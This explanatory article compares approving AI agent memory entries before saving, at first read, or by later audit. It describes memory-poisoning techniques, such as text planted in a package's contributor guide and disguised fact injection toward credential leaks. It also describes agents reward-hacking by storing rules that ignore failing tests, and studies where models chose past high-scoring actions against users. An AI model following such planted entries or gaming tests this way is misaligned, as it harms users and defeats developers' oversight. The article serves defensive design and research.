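# Reviewing AI agent memory before it is saved, when it is first read, or afterwards by audit

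## How agents store and reuse memory, and where a person can intervene

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, such as reading a file, opening a web page or running a command, and chooses each step based on the results so far. The model works from its context, which is the text it is given when it produces an output, and a new session starts without the text from earlier ones. Agent memory is the usual way to carry information between sessions. The agent, or a program running beside it, writes notes to a file or database, and later sessions load some of those notes into the context. A coding agent can then remember the command that builds a project, and a travel assistant can book aisle seats without asking again.

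Memory of this kind is now common, and many users have it without having chosen to switch it on. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes automatically by default in local sessions, and GitHub announced the same default for two of its paid plans in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

A memory entry is one stored item: a fact, a preference, a lesson or a procedure. An entry is bad if a fully informed reviewer would not have allowed it, whatever its origin. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* how memory changes the safety problem. An agent that starts every task from nothing can be considered safe if its prompt is clean and its tool calls are properly authorised. Those checks are no longer enough once old notes can influence or authorise its next action. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such systems and found 269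 that touch on retrieval, 88 on auditing and 27 on rollback. They call the collection a scoped map, not a census, but it clearly leans towards storing and retrieving memory.

### From a failed test to a standing rule

Suppose a coding agent working on a repository (the code and history of one software project) saves an ordinary entry like this: "The integration tests in this repository are flaky; failures can be ignored." Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and a flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The entry makes two claims that should be considered separately. The first is factual and may well be true. The second is a permission, and it doesn't follow from the first, because a flaky test sometimes fails because of a real fault in the code.

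A memory entry begins as an observation. For example, an agent edits a file, runs the tests and gets one failure, then runs them again and gets none. At this point, the full record is in the agent's context: the commands, the error message and both test runs.

Extraction reduces that record to a candidate entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways this happens. An explicit instruction can tell the agent to save something, in which case the instruction also supplies the wording. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of every session, can let the agent save whatever looks relevant. Compaction, which summarises a long history when the context fills up or the session ends, can store the claim along with everything else. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill.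 The flaky-tests claim could be stored in any of these ways. It would probably do most damage as a skill, because a release procedure that omits the integration tests would directly change what the agent does, without the agent having to infer in a later session that it should skip them.

Agents tend to save a memory as soon as the model decides to write it. Dash and colleagues report that current systems typically don't validate the memory before storing it, and they list this among the systems' structural weaknesses.

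Agents differ in how they process new notes. In the example in OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a travel agent first collects candidate notes in a staging area for the session, then a separate job merges them into long-term memory, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. OpenAI calls this consolidation the most sensitive and error-prone stage of the cycle, and lists promoting noisy or speculative notes as one of the possible failures. Merging also produces derived entries, which come from summarising, combining or reasoning over earlier ones. For example, an entry about flaky tests might be combined with one about running the unit tests before each commit to produce "Only the unit tests need to pass before a merge", even though nobody observed this. A derived entry can also seem more authoritative than its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*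 (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that distilling a poisoned entry into a general lesson may raise both its retrieval priority and its apparent authority.

Three weeks later, a different session changes the code that issues refunds, and retrieval adds the old entry to the context. An integration test fails, this time because the new code pays some customers twice. The agent attributes the failure to known flakiness and submits the change for merging. It might have acted differently, because Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code treats its notes as context, not as enforced configuration. A bad entry makes a bad action more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so several harmless sessions are poor evidence that an entry is sound.

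### Searched memory and always-loaded memory

Retrieval takes two forms. OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, fetches stored entries only when it calls a memory-search tool. The other, Hermes, loads its notes whether or not they are relevant to the task. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the Hermes documentation, two small files (2,200 characters of notes and 1,375 characters about the user) go into the system prompt at the start of every session as a frozen snapshot. The agent has no "read" command for these files because they are already in its prompt. Hermes uses a separate tool to search past conversations.

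There are decent reasons to load all memories into every session. OpenAI chose that design for its travel agent because it considered search brittle: a differently phrased request can miss the relevant entry or return a preference that a newer one has replaced. The drawback is that a bad entry is present in every session, not only when a query matches it.

A first-read gate, a check that an entry must pass before it first enters the context, fits searched memory well. The search retrieves a particular entry for a particular task, so a reviewer could see the flaky-tests entry next to the refund change it is about to affect. Nobody has to review entries that no search returns. With an always-loaded file, all the new entries come up for their first read together at the start of the next session, whatever that session is for, and the gate has to hold them back until someone approves them. In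 practice this is close to a check before saving, run later and in a batch, and the reviewer loses the main advantage of waiting, which was knowing what the entry would be used for.

Real products mix the two forms, and where such a gate could go depends on how they do it. Claude Code keeps an index file and a separate topic file for each memory. It loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever limit comes first, into every conversation, and reads the topic files on demand. A gate on the topic files alone would miss the example entry if the index line already read "integration tests: flaky, ignore failures", because that line is enough to cause the harm. According to an engineering post by GitHub (2026), Copilot puts the most recent memories for a repository into the prompt, then prompts the agent to check each one against the code before applying it. This check happens at reading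 time, but the entry is already in the context, so the check comes slightly later than a strict first-read gate would.

### Haste, planting and convenience

The same sentence about flaky tests can get into the store in quite different ways.

Most simply, the agent generalised too fast. It saw one failure and one pass, perhaps on a slow machine, and recorded them as a property of the whole test suite. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem with skills, where an agent derives a procedure from one successful run and reuses it where it no longer fits. An agent can also overstate a claim when writing it down. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a user supplied a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes reduced the agent's reliance on it. This suggests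 a reviewer can usefully correct the wording of an entry without discarding it.

An outsider may instead have planted the claim. This is called memory poisoning, and it means placing text where an agent will store it and later treat it as its own knowledge. An attacker could, for example, write in a downloaded package's contributor guide that integration failures are a known nuisance and don't block merging. The line needs no command such as "remember this", because the agent stores it for looking like the sort of fact its instructions tell it to keep. Dash and colleagues call this technique policy-conformant fact injection. Their example is a network document that presents re-entering one's credentials at an outside address as standard procedure. Success rates for such attacks differ widely between agents, and the attacker doesn't have to be present when the entry takes effect.

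The remaining possibility is that the agent's aims have shifted. Developers want working software, but the signal the agent gets may only be whether the task counted as passed. An agent that has come to pursue that signal may record a rule that lets it disregard failing tests, because the rule is useful to it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on supervising agents that learn from experience, describes a version that runs through memory, in which agents extract heuristics that accompanied past success and reuse them as shortcuts. Such rules can be selected without any scheming by the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that where a system ties the retention of memories to task performance, entries associated with success gain standing regardless of how safe they are, which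 would favor a rule for ignoring failed tests.

This origin has been studied least, and most existing experiments address it only indirectly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. They then placed these histories in the context windows of seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one example, a service agent hands out refunds nobody requested because earlier refunds had brought good ratings. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure measures how readily models follow a convenient precedent, not how often they would record one.

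In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its own strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. No attacker was involved, but the experiment doesn't show an agent recording a rule because the rule suits it. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that most work on memory risks has assumed an outside adversary. They instead study agents with simulated bad aims that write the memory entries themselves. Similarly, nine of the twelve earlier surveys that Lin and colleagues compare with their own leave out unintended risks such as drift.

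Memory entries can have identical wording but different provenance, the record of where an entry came from and what it was derived from. A store that keeps only the wording discards that record.

### Where a check can go, and how to compare the places

With the checks marked in bold, the life of an entry runs as follows:

observe → extract → **write gate** → save → merge → select → **first-read gate** → place in context → act → **audit and rollback**

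A write gate requires an entry to pass a check before the agent can save it. A first-read gate lets the agent save the entry but keeps it out of the context until a person or an automated check approves it. An audit inspects entries that are already in use. It is paired with rollback, which either restores the whole store to an earlier state or removes chosen entries along with anything the agent derived from them. All three affect only later sessions, because in the session that produced the entry, the agent still has the failed test and its own conclusion in the context.

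If a reviewer approves two entries and the agent then merges them into a third, it isn't clear that the approvals carry over. A strict gate would treat the merged entry as new.

A person or a program can do any of these checks, or a program can settle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. Hermes automatically scans for attack patterns at its write gate and offers human approval as an option. Copilot has the agent check each memory when reading it, by looking up the lines of code that the memory cites. This works well for a claim such as "the version number must match in these three files", but poorly for the flaky-tests entry, because the cited test file may exist as described while no line in it settles whether failures may be ignored. Referral might handle that entry better. A simple rule could approve build commands and file locations automatically and send a person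 any entry that gives permission to skip, ignore or disable something.

Most experiments on memory checks test programs rather than people, so a filter's detection rate doesn't predict what a developer would catch when a one-line note appears in the middle of other work. The developer may do worse because they aren't paying attention, or much better because they know, for example, that last month's failures were all real.

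Three criteria help to compare the positions, alongside the plain question of whether a reviewer can recognise a bad entry at all.

The exposure window is the time during which a bad entry can influence the agent before a reviewer reaches it. If a reviewer at the write gate rejects the flaky-tests entry, the window is zero. If the gate wrongly lets the entry through, the window stays open as it would without a gate. If an audit finds the entry after a month, the window covers every session that month that had the entry in its context. Some systems also limit exposure without a reviewer. Copilot's memories expire after 28 days, as GitHub (2026) announced when it opened the feature to paid plans. A memory can last longer, though, because the design encourages the agent to store it again, with a fresh date, when its citations check out and it seems useful.

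Reviewer effort is the time and attention that checking takes, including interruptions. A false block rejects or withholds a sound entry, so the agent loses useful information. For example, if a correct entry saying that the tests time out on slow machines is blocked, the agent has to rediscover this in every later session.

Reversibility is how much of the damage someone can undo after finding the entry. Ding and colleagues separate three operations that are often all called "rollback": reverting stored state, compensating for a partly finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system. In the example, deleting the entry and any rule derived from it is quick. Reworking the code changes that were merged because of it takes longer. Editing the memory store cannot recover the money from customers who were refunded twice. Reworking the code also requires a record, made when the agent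 acted, of which entries it relied on. Without one, a reviewer who finds the flaky-tests entry won't know which merges to recheck.

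## The case for approval before an entry is saved

An agent saves an entry once but may read it hundreds of times. Supporters of approval before saving argue that a reviewer who stops a bad entry at this stage also prevents every error that would have followed from it. They add that the evidence for the entry is still at hand, because the session that produced it has only just happened, and that the agent hasn't yet built anything on the entry, so a rejection leaves no derived entries to clean up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the decision to write as the boundary of an agent's plasticity, meaning that it settles which experiences can have a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour.

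### One decision, many later reads

*MemDoctor* (2026) reports what happens when wrong entries are saved. The researchers planted errors as a multimodal agent (one that handles images as well as text) wrote to its memory, then tracked them to the end of the dialogue. Of 133 distorted entries, 80% were still in memory at that point. The agent answered wrongly in 45% of these cases, compared with 2% in the control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted entry. Leaving a fact out did less harm. The agent then answered wrongly in 28% of cases, compared with 3%.

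The experiment also suggests why a later check is harder. A model that looked for the fault afterwards found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the fault to the step that composes the answer, because the stored record appeared to support the answer. Reviewers can therefore end up checking an answer against a false value in the store. These results come from 20 scenes and one model, and a person who remembered the dialogue might do better than the program that did the diagnosing.

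Blocking a sound entry can do as much harm as saving a distorted one. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), giving three models a distorted memory instead of a correct one raised their failure rates by 83.8 to 93.0 percentage points. Removing a valid memory raised them by 92.8 to 99.5 points on questions that required that information. The harm is probably smaller in everyday work, where an agent can often look a fact up again, but rejecting every doubtful entry still has a downside.

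Programs did the selecting in those experiments, but people made the strictest selection in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). It compared four policies: storing every finished task, storing those that passed a rough automatic evaluation, storing only those that passed a strict human evaluation, and adding nothing. Strict human selection consistently beat both storing everything and adding nothing. The paper attributes this to agents following precedent. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, including its mistakes. This is good evidence for selecting entries before they are saved, but the evaluators judged finished tasks, and it is probably easier to tell whether a task went well than whether a general rule drawn from it will hold next month.

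The case for approval before saving is strongest for memory that loads into every session, because the agent rereads a bad entry each time. According to Nous Research, the main notes file in Hermes typically holds 8 to 15 entries, which a person can read in a few minutes. At five sessions a day, one bad note in that file would load into about a hundred sessions in a working month. Approval is harder to justify for a large store that the agent searches, because the reviewer has to read every proposal, including the many that no search will ever return. If one proposal in fifty is bad, the reviewer has to read about fifty to stop one.

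Review before saving can also keep an error from being copied into later entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes the propagation of an error, where a stored mistake affects what the agent does, from its reproduction. In reproduction, a faulty rule shapes the agent's next attempts at a task, and the agent then draws a new rule containing the same error from those attempts. Deleting the first rule doesn't by itself remove the second. A reviewer who rejects the first rule before the agent saves it has only one version of the error to deal with. This advantage is smaller when the proposed entry merges older ones, because the mistake may already be in one of them.

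Ding and colleagues argue that an entry should first receive authority and provenance when it is written, and that no later stage can govern an entry that lacks authority. *Memory Is a Derivation* describes a model that turned somebody's plans for the future into an activity already under way, and joined individually supported facts into a relation that the history didn't establish. A reviewer with the conversation open could spot both changes, but would have little reason to doubt the finished sentence if they saw it alone.

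### How a proposal reaches a reviewer

In the full form of staged approval, the agent proposes an entry and the system holds it where retrieval can't reach it. The system then attaches the source and a diff showing what the proposal would add, change or delete. A reviewer approves, edits or rejects the entry. Existing systems do this to different degrees.

Hermes has a setting that requires approval before an entry is saved, `write_approval`, which is off by default. Nous Research presents it as the fix when an agent has saved a wrong assumption about its user. When the setting is on and the user is working at the interactive command line, Hermes asks for approval immediately, since entries are short enough to read in full. On messaging platforms, in scripts, and in the background review that runs after a turn, Hermes adds proposed entries to a pending list and tags the automatic ones. The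 user can approve or reject pending entries one at a time or all together.

If a proposal would change or remove an existing entry, the pending list shows that entry in full. Hermes rejects the approved change if the entry no longer matches the text shown. Otherwise, a person could approve a correction and overwrite something they had never seen.

Hermes has a separate approval switch for skills, which is also off by default. A skill file is too long for a chat message, so the user sees a one-line gist in the chat and must open the full diff elsewhere. Hermes lets the user approve the skill from the gist alone. This is a weak check on a release procedure that is missing a step, because the gist is unlikely to mention the omission. And if a user turns on approval for memories but forgets the switch for skills, the flaky-tests claim could still be saved without approval as a skill, the form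 in which it would probably do the most damage.

*Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an agent that can search a knowledge base and add to it. The model writes a small program for each request. Searches run without approval, but the system pauses the program before every save and records the pending call, including the document's name and content, which the developer can show to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the system replays the program with the recorded results of the finished steps and then saves the document. A rejection ends the run without saving. The pending call can wait even while the agent is dormant. Unlike the Hermes pending list, this design stops the program at the save, so later steps have to wait too.

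The pending call contains the content to be saved but no separate record of where it came from. The tutorial's sample script also prints the pending saves and then immediately approves the first one automatically. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a developer copied the script into a product, it would approve saves without anyone reviewing them.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that works with different storage systems. Its optional governance channel comes closest to the full procedure. The reviewer receives the agent's original request, a diff against the current state of the store and the agent's reasoning, if the agent supplies it. Pending entries cannot be retrieved. The reviewer can approve or reject the proposal, merge it into an existing entry, or delete an older entry that it replaces. The channel also covers merges that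 the agent proposes, so an entry made from two approved entries can itself be sent for approval.

Here too, approval is off by default and applies only when an agent requests it or a policy rule requires it. The source is an optional field, so a reviewer may not see one, although the same field later proved the best way to clean up a poisoned store. Munirathinam's claim that no memory framework lets a person review writes before they enter long-term storage seems too strong now. The Hermes setting allows such review, and Odin AI's *memory api reference* describes separate lists of pending and approved memories.

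The memorywire interface also tracks which patterns a person always approves or rejects. After a set number of consistent decisions, it can allow matching proposals automatically, while still logging each one. This would spare people from repeatedly confirming build commands, but it could also let a harmful entry through because it resembles harmless ones. If a developer has approved twenty notes about how to run the tests, the flaky-tests entry might be approved automatically, depending on how narrowly the software defines a pattern. Consistent approvals can also come from a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading. Entries that grant a permission should therefore always go to a person. Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 operators but hasn't run it, so there is no evidence yet on how well people review in this interface.

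### Rejected entries that still have an effect

Approval before saving is of little use if the agent can write to memory without it. An agent that keeps its notes in an ordinary text file and can run shell commands could in principle change the file without using its memory tool. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* presents a design called Mediated Write-Path that prevents this. The program that runs the agent has no permission to write to memory and can only submit candidate entries to a single commit gate, which accepts or rejects them.

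The paper distinguishes two failures. In the first, a rejected entry reaches the store anyway. A rejection must not add a row to the store, add an entry to the search index or advance the store's version number. In the second, the rejected entry stays out of the store, but its content still reaches the agent's next turn and can influence its reasoning.

LateGate, a baseline used to test whether the position of the gate matters, applied the same policy but wrote entries first and rolled back the rejected ones afterwards. Rollback removed the stored objects, but the version number had already advanced, and diagnostic probes showed that the rejected entry had been visible before the rollback. If several sessions share a store, one of them could read the entry in that interval.

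With the gate in front of the store, none of the 150 attack trials left a trace of the rejected entry there. This is largely by design, since a program without write permission cannot leave one. The result for the second failure, in which rejected content reaches the agent's next turn, is more informative. Even with the store clean, this happened in 100% of cases until the researchers connected the gate's verdicts to the agent's loop of acting and observing, which reduced the rate to 0%.

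The gate in these tests was a program that relied on trusted labels for each candidate's source and class. Among the attacks where the labels mattered, it still kept out at least 86.7% of rejected entries when a random 20% of labels were wrong. The protection collapsed when an attacker forged labels. The gate also saved every tested payload that came from a compatible source and contained no suspicious keywords. The flaky-tests sentence would fit that description if it came from the agent's own work on the repository. Controlling who can write to memory is therefore a separate job from judging what they write, and a human reviewer would be most useful for judging the content.

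Even with the coupling in place, approval protects only later sessions, because the agent has already read the web page or test log that the proposed entry came from. A reviewer who rejects an entry because it came from a malicious page should probably end the current session too.

How much this matters depends on how long a session lasts. At the command line, Hermes starts a new session each time the user launches it. Nous Research warns that a chat on a messaging platform can run for weeks as a single session if the user never resets it. The approval setting applies to saved notes and doesn't remove anything from transcripts, so a later session that searches past conversations for "integration tests" could also retrieve a rejected claim.

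### The flaky-tests entry at the gate

Suppose the coding agent ends its session by proposing the flaky-tests entry, which adds a single line. If the system also attaches the source, the reviewer sees two test runs on the same code, one failed and one passed. Those runs are weak evidence for a claim about the whole test suite, and they don't justify ignoring failures.

An automated gate could apply a similar standard. SAGE-Mem, the system in *Before It Persists*, stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and nothing contradicts them. Under this rule, one failure and one pass should remain evidence and not become a belief. The rule works less well for the second half of the sentence, because no number of test runs can show that failures may be ignored. Whoever is responsible for the software must decide whether that risk is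 acceptable.

Rejecting the entry would stop the bad permission but lose a useful observation. *StateWise* (2026) tested this trade-off on 150 cases by corrupting or removing a single memory record while keeping everything else the same. The corrupted record substantially impaired the agent's work and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. The better choice here is to edit the entry, for example to "One integration test failed and then passed on unchanged code; cause unknown. Report further failures." Hermes offers only approval or rejection for pending memories, so its user would have to approve the original and edit it before the next session, or reject it and ask the agent for a new version.

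The source matters most if an outsider planted the claim. A reviewer who sees that the sentence came from a downloaded package's contributor guide has a good reason to reject it, but the wording alone would not reveal the problem. The test log looks the same whether the agent recorded the rule because it makes tasks easier to pass or made an honest but hasty generalisation. The reviewer doesn't have to determine which of these happened, because the permission lacks support in every case.

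A reviewer could still approve the entry. Nobody yet knows about the refund change that will come three weeks later, and a developer who has spent the month rerunning slow tests may find the entry sensible. Even if the reviewer rejects it, the agent may dismiss another failure the same afternoon, so the reviewer should also tell the agent why the entry was wrong.

### Notes that can't wait

One objection to approval is that agents need their notes at once. MemberJunction's *Agent In-Flight Memory Writes* (2026), a design document, describes this problem in a software project whose agents could save lasting memories only through a scheduled job that ran about every 15 minutes. A user who says "I don't like blue charts" expects the agent to remember this next time, so the project approved a design in which agents save such notes during the run and mark them as provisional. These developers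 found 15 minutes too long, and waiting for a person to approve each entry could take much longer.

Supporters of approval before saving can reply that delaying an entry does little harm, because the session that produced it still has the same information in its context. Hermes loads its notes only when a session starts, so the agent loses almost nothing if the user reviews the pending entries before the next session. Approvals in Cloudflare's tutorial can also stay pending from one request to the next, although the program stays paused in the meantime.

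When entries need approval before they are saved, the next session may start before anyone has reviewed the queue, and the agent then works without notes that may have been useful. Users can also forget that the queue exists, which has the same effect as rejecting every entry. Nous Research lists unapproved writes among the things to check when an agent seems to have forgotten what a user told it.

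Saving entries provisionally avoids the wait, but if later sessions can read them before a reviewer decides, the exposure window reopens and the check is no longer a write gate. A narrower exception would skip review for preferences the user has just typed, such as the one about blue charts, because a second approval adds little when the reviewer would also be the source. The system would have to distinguish the user's own words from similar requests in documents, because, as Dash and colleagues point out, outside text can also contain explicit instructions to save something. Anything the agent inferred or took from a file or web page would stay in the queue. The flaky-tests entry could wait a week with little harm, because the agent would rerun failed tests and report them as it would have done without the note.

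## The case for review when a saved entry is first read

Agents save many entries that no later session uses, so reviewing everything in advance wastes effort. A first-read gate delays review until a session is about to load an entry, when the reviewer can see what the session needs it for. The session may also load several entries together, so the reviewer can check for notes that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination.

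Waiting until an entry is first read can greatly reduce the number of entries to review. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), game-playing agents built up 3,262 memories, and only 632 (19%) ever surfaced without a deliberate search. Searches may have reached some of the others, so the share that a reviewer could skip is probably below 81%. Reads also concentrate on a few entries, so one approval of a popular entry would cover many later reads. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of memory in teams of agents, the most-used tenth of memories received between 21.1% and 62.0% of all insertions into a context, depending on the setting.

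But an agent can retrieve an entry without using it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 runs in which a coding agent with one of three memory systems fixed bugs in Python projects. A program judged each entry that reached the agent. On average, 71.5 to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system, and the agent acted on only 0.40 to 4.08%. A person checking every entry when it is first retrieved would still read many that make no difference. An automated relevance check before the reviewer sees the entries would probably help more than a better review screen.

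The task matters because a true note can mislead when it is applied to a different situation. *RaMem* (2026) uses the term "context collapse" for cases where an agent retrieves a memory that is related to its query but comes from a different situation, and treats it as evidence. To prevent this, RaMem stores each memory with the conditions it came from, such as the time of the event and the people involved. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) similarly uses trusted labels, such as the account or project, to decide whether a memory is eligible for the current query. A program can compare such labels, but it takes someone who knows the software to judge whether one odd test run three weeks ago has any bearing on today's refund code.

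Lin and colleagues point out that entries that pass review individually can conflict when a system assembles them, and Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built attacks from notes that each look plausible alone. Review at first read helps with this only if the reviewer also sees the approved entries loading alongside the new one. Otherwise, three notes from an attacker could come up in three different sessions, and the reviewer would approve each without seeing the other two.

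### From saved to released

The agent first saves the entry with the status "unreviewed" and a copy of its source, such as the commands and test output behind it. The source has to be saved with the entry because the session that produced it will be over by the time someone reviews it. The reviewer may also not be the person who ran that session. Copilot makes its facts about a repository available to every user with access to its memory there, so a newcomer to the team could be the first to trigger a read.

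The status must keep the entry out of the context. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, the system excludes only inactive memories, so it can still retrieve provisional ones. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of coding agents, describes a stricter read path that rejects any entry marked as requiring review. A background job that merges entries also reads them, so it must preserve the unreviewed status. If it combines the unreviewed flaky-tests note with an approved one, the result must also be marked unreviewed, or the claim can enter the context reworded but still unreviewed.

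Next, the system intercepts the entry on its way into the context. A gate that checks only search results can miss planted text. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory, gives an example in which a search returned 12 facts and the memory system then followed links from them to seven stored episodes. The planted text was in one of the episodes and in none of the facts. A gate that checks entries only when the agent opens them in full can miss text shown in search previews. One of the systems that Xu and colleagues tested shows the agent previews of the ten best matches before it opens any, and a preview of the flaky-tests entry would probably contain the whole sentence. The safest place for the gate is therefore the last step before the model, where the program assembles the text.

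When an entry is first read, the reviewer can see it next to the current task, its source and the other entries about to load. The screen also has to show whether anything has replaced the source, because a link to the original isn't always enough. In an experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherited a memory derived from a day 31 record, which a new record replaced on day 68. Nobody updated the memory, and it still linked to the original record, so a reviewer who opened only that record would have found that it agreed with the memory.

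Finally, the reviewer releases, edits or withholds the entry. Releasing the entry puts it into the context and records the approval, and editing does the same with corrected wording. The system should distinguish between withholding an entry for the current task, which leaves it unreviewed so that it can come up for review again, and withholding it permanently, which removes it from retrieval.

### How long an approval lasts

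A first-read gate checks an entry once and stores the result, while a filter that runs at every read repeats its checks each time. The filter in DreamBench-SWE checks on each retrieval whether an entry belongs to the current repository and files, whether it has expired, and whether a newer entry has replaced it. *MemLineage* (2026) checks the cryptographic signature on every retrieved entry and drops any that fail.

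Such filters can catch entries that a one-time approval misses, such as one that expired after it was approved. They also add processing time to every query. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents an automated filter that checks each entry once, before saving, and reports that this takes about 2 milliseconds per entry, whereas a consensus check after retrieval has to be repeated and takes longer as more entries are retrieved. Repeated checks are practical for a program but not for a person, who would have to approve the same build command every morning.

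There is little direct evidence that the every-read filter in DreamBench-SWE works. Its designers planned to compare it with plain similarity search but didn't run that comparison, and the measured rate of harmful memories was zero in every condition, including one without the filter. *MemGuard* (2026) offers better support for continued checking. It stores the results of automated verification with each entry and uses them when retrieving, merging and retiring entries. Verifying entries only once also helped, but it didn't account for most of the improvement. This favours having a person approve each entry once and a program check at each read whether that approval still holds. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) instead proposes automated screening both when the agent saves an entry and when it retrieves it.

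An approval should lapse when anyone edits the entry, since the reviewer approved particular words. Adding "failures can be ignored" to a note about an unreliable test, for example, changes what the agent may do. A signature like the one MemLineage uses could tie the approval to the exact text. Asking for approval again after every edit may not be much of a burden, at least for some kinds of work. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, at most four memories per setting were revised more than once on the planning and coding benchmarks, though one question-answering setting had 47 such memories, including one that the system revised seven times.

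Merged entries and entries whose source has been replaced also need new approval, for the reasons given earlier about derived entries.

The hardest case is when an entry is later used for a different kind of task. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) distinguishes whether a memory is valid from how much checking a particular action needs. The same memory may be merely relevant to one action but critical to another. An approval should therefore record the kind of action it was for, and perhaps the part of the project. Sharing an entry more widely can have the same effect as changing the task. Lin and colleagues note that when a private entry becomes shared, a second agent may gain access to evidence collected for a different purpose.

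Someone then has to decide what counts as a different kind of task. If the categories are too narrow, someone has to review the same entry manually in nearly every session. If they are too broad, an entry approved during a documentation fix can be used without another review in work on the code that pays customers. A workable start might be to separate reading and drafting from actions such as merging, deploying and sending money, and to require another review when an entry approved for the first group is about to be used in the second.

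### Choosing entries before the agent runs

MemoSync, a research system for coding agents, comes closest to having a person review a saved entry when it is first read. To design it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the developer and a researcher spent half of it going through the developer's own conversation logs, configuration files and stored memories.

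Nine of the 12 couldn't tell which entries the agent had picked when responding to a prompt. They wanted to see which entries it planned to use and how, and to be able to change that plan before it responded. "Before it starts generating, I want to see what it plans to use," one of them said. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this gave them only the agent's own account.

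All 12 developers in these interviews also wanted the agent to ask before writing to memory, so the interviews don't settle the argument in favour of checking at reading time. Their behaviour is better evidence than their stated preferences. Eleven rarely inspected individual entries, and ten typically checked memory only when a result went wrong. One opened an agent's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. People who behave like this might look at six entries attached to their current task, even if they would never work through the whole list.

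In the finished system, when the developer types a request, a panel called "Working Memory for This Turn" lists the entries that MemoSync proposes to give the agent. Each row shows the entry's scope (personal, project or session) and a sentence on how the agent is expected to use it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional developer, Ben, who is adding a second payment provider to an online shop. One row holds a rule about order totals, and the agent is expected to compute the total from stored prices, not from what the customer's browser sends.

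Ben can remove a row, add an entry that was not selected, or ask for changes in plain language. He adds a rule about authentication, then types a request to include anything on the server setup and drop the entries on commit style. The agent begins only when he presses a start button that confirms six entries. MemoSync selects entries in a separate branch of the conversation, so the reasoning about rejected candidates stays out of the agent's main context. This prevents one of the ways, described in the last section, that rejected content can still reach the agent's next turn.

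MemoSync differs somewhat from a first-read gate because its panel appears on every turn, even for entries the developer has confirmed many times, and because the developer has already approved each entry before it was saved. The rows also show scope and expected use, but not the original evidence. In a trial with 132 participants, people using MemoSync did better on the programming tasks than people using two simpler memory designs, but Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the selection panel. Two of the nine developers who later used the system for a week wanted it to skip this confirmation when their instructions were simple. Asking once per entry would remove much of the repetition.

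The expected-use sentence is perhaps the best idea here, and a first-read gate should copy it. It lets the reviewer judge whether the agent should do something now, which is easier than judging whether a note is true. But a model writes the sentence, and the agent may do something else. In the illustration, the agent starts to read the order total from the browser's request while citing the rule against doing so, and Ben has to stop the run. The sentence can also be accurate but too vague to help. If an agent had come to favour shortcuts, a model could describe the use of the flaky-tests entry as "interpret test results", which would tell the reviewer very little.

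### Checking against the current code

GitHub Copilot checks some memories against the current code before using them, according to GitHub's documentation. It stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it. When a fact seems relevant, Copilot checks those citations against the current branch, the version of the code it is working on, and according to GitHub it uses only facts that pass. In its engineering post, GitHub makes a slightly weaker claim, that a prompt instructs the agent to check the cited lines and encourages it to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory. The agent does the checking itself, and neither account describes a separate program that would block an entry if the agent skipped this step. Part of the process is visible in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, where the agent can upvote a memory it has verified, or downvote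 an outdated one and save a replacement.

There is good reason to review a memory when it is read, because its correctness can depend on what happens after it is saved. A logging convention that the agent noticed on one branch may change, or the team may abandon the branch without merging it. Whether the memory is correct then depends on which branch a future session works on, and no reviewer could know that when the agent saved it. GitHub considered using a background service to clean up the memory store instead, but expected high costs and complexity. Conflicts would also still need to be resolved at reading time.

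To test the design, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all test cases. That is encouraging, but GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and memories that contradict the code should be the easiest for this check to catch. User preferences can't be checked against code, so Copilot relies on its "best judgment" about whether they still apply. Preferences, like permission to ignore a failing test, are therefore better referred to a person while the task is on the screen.

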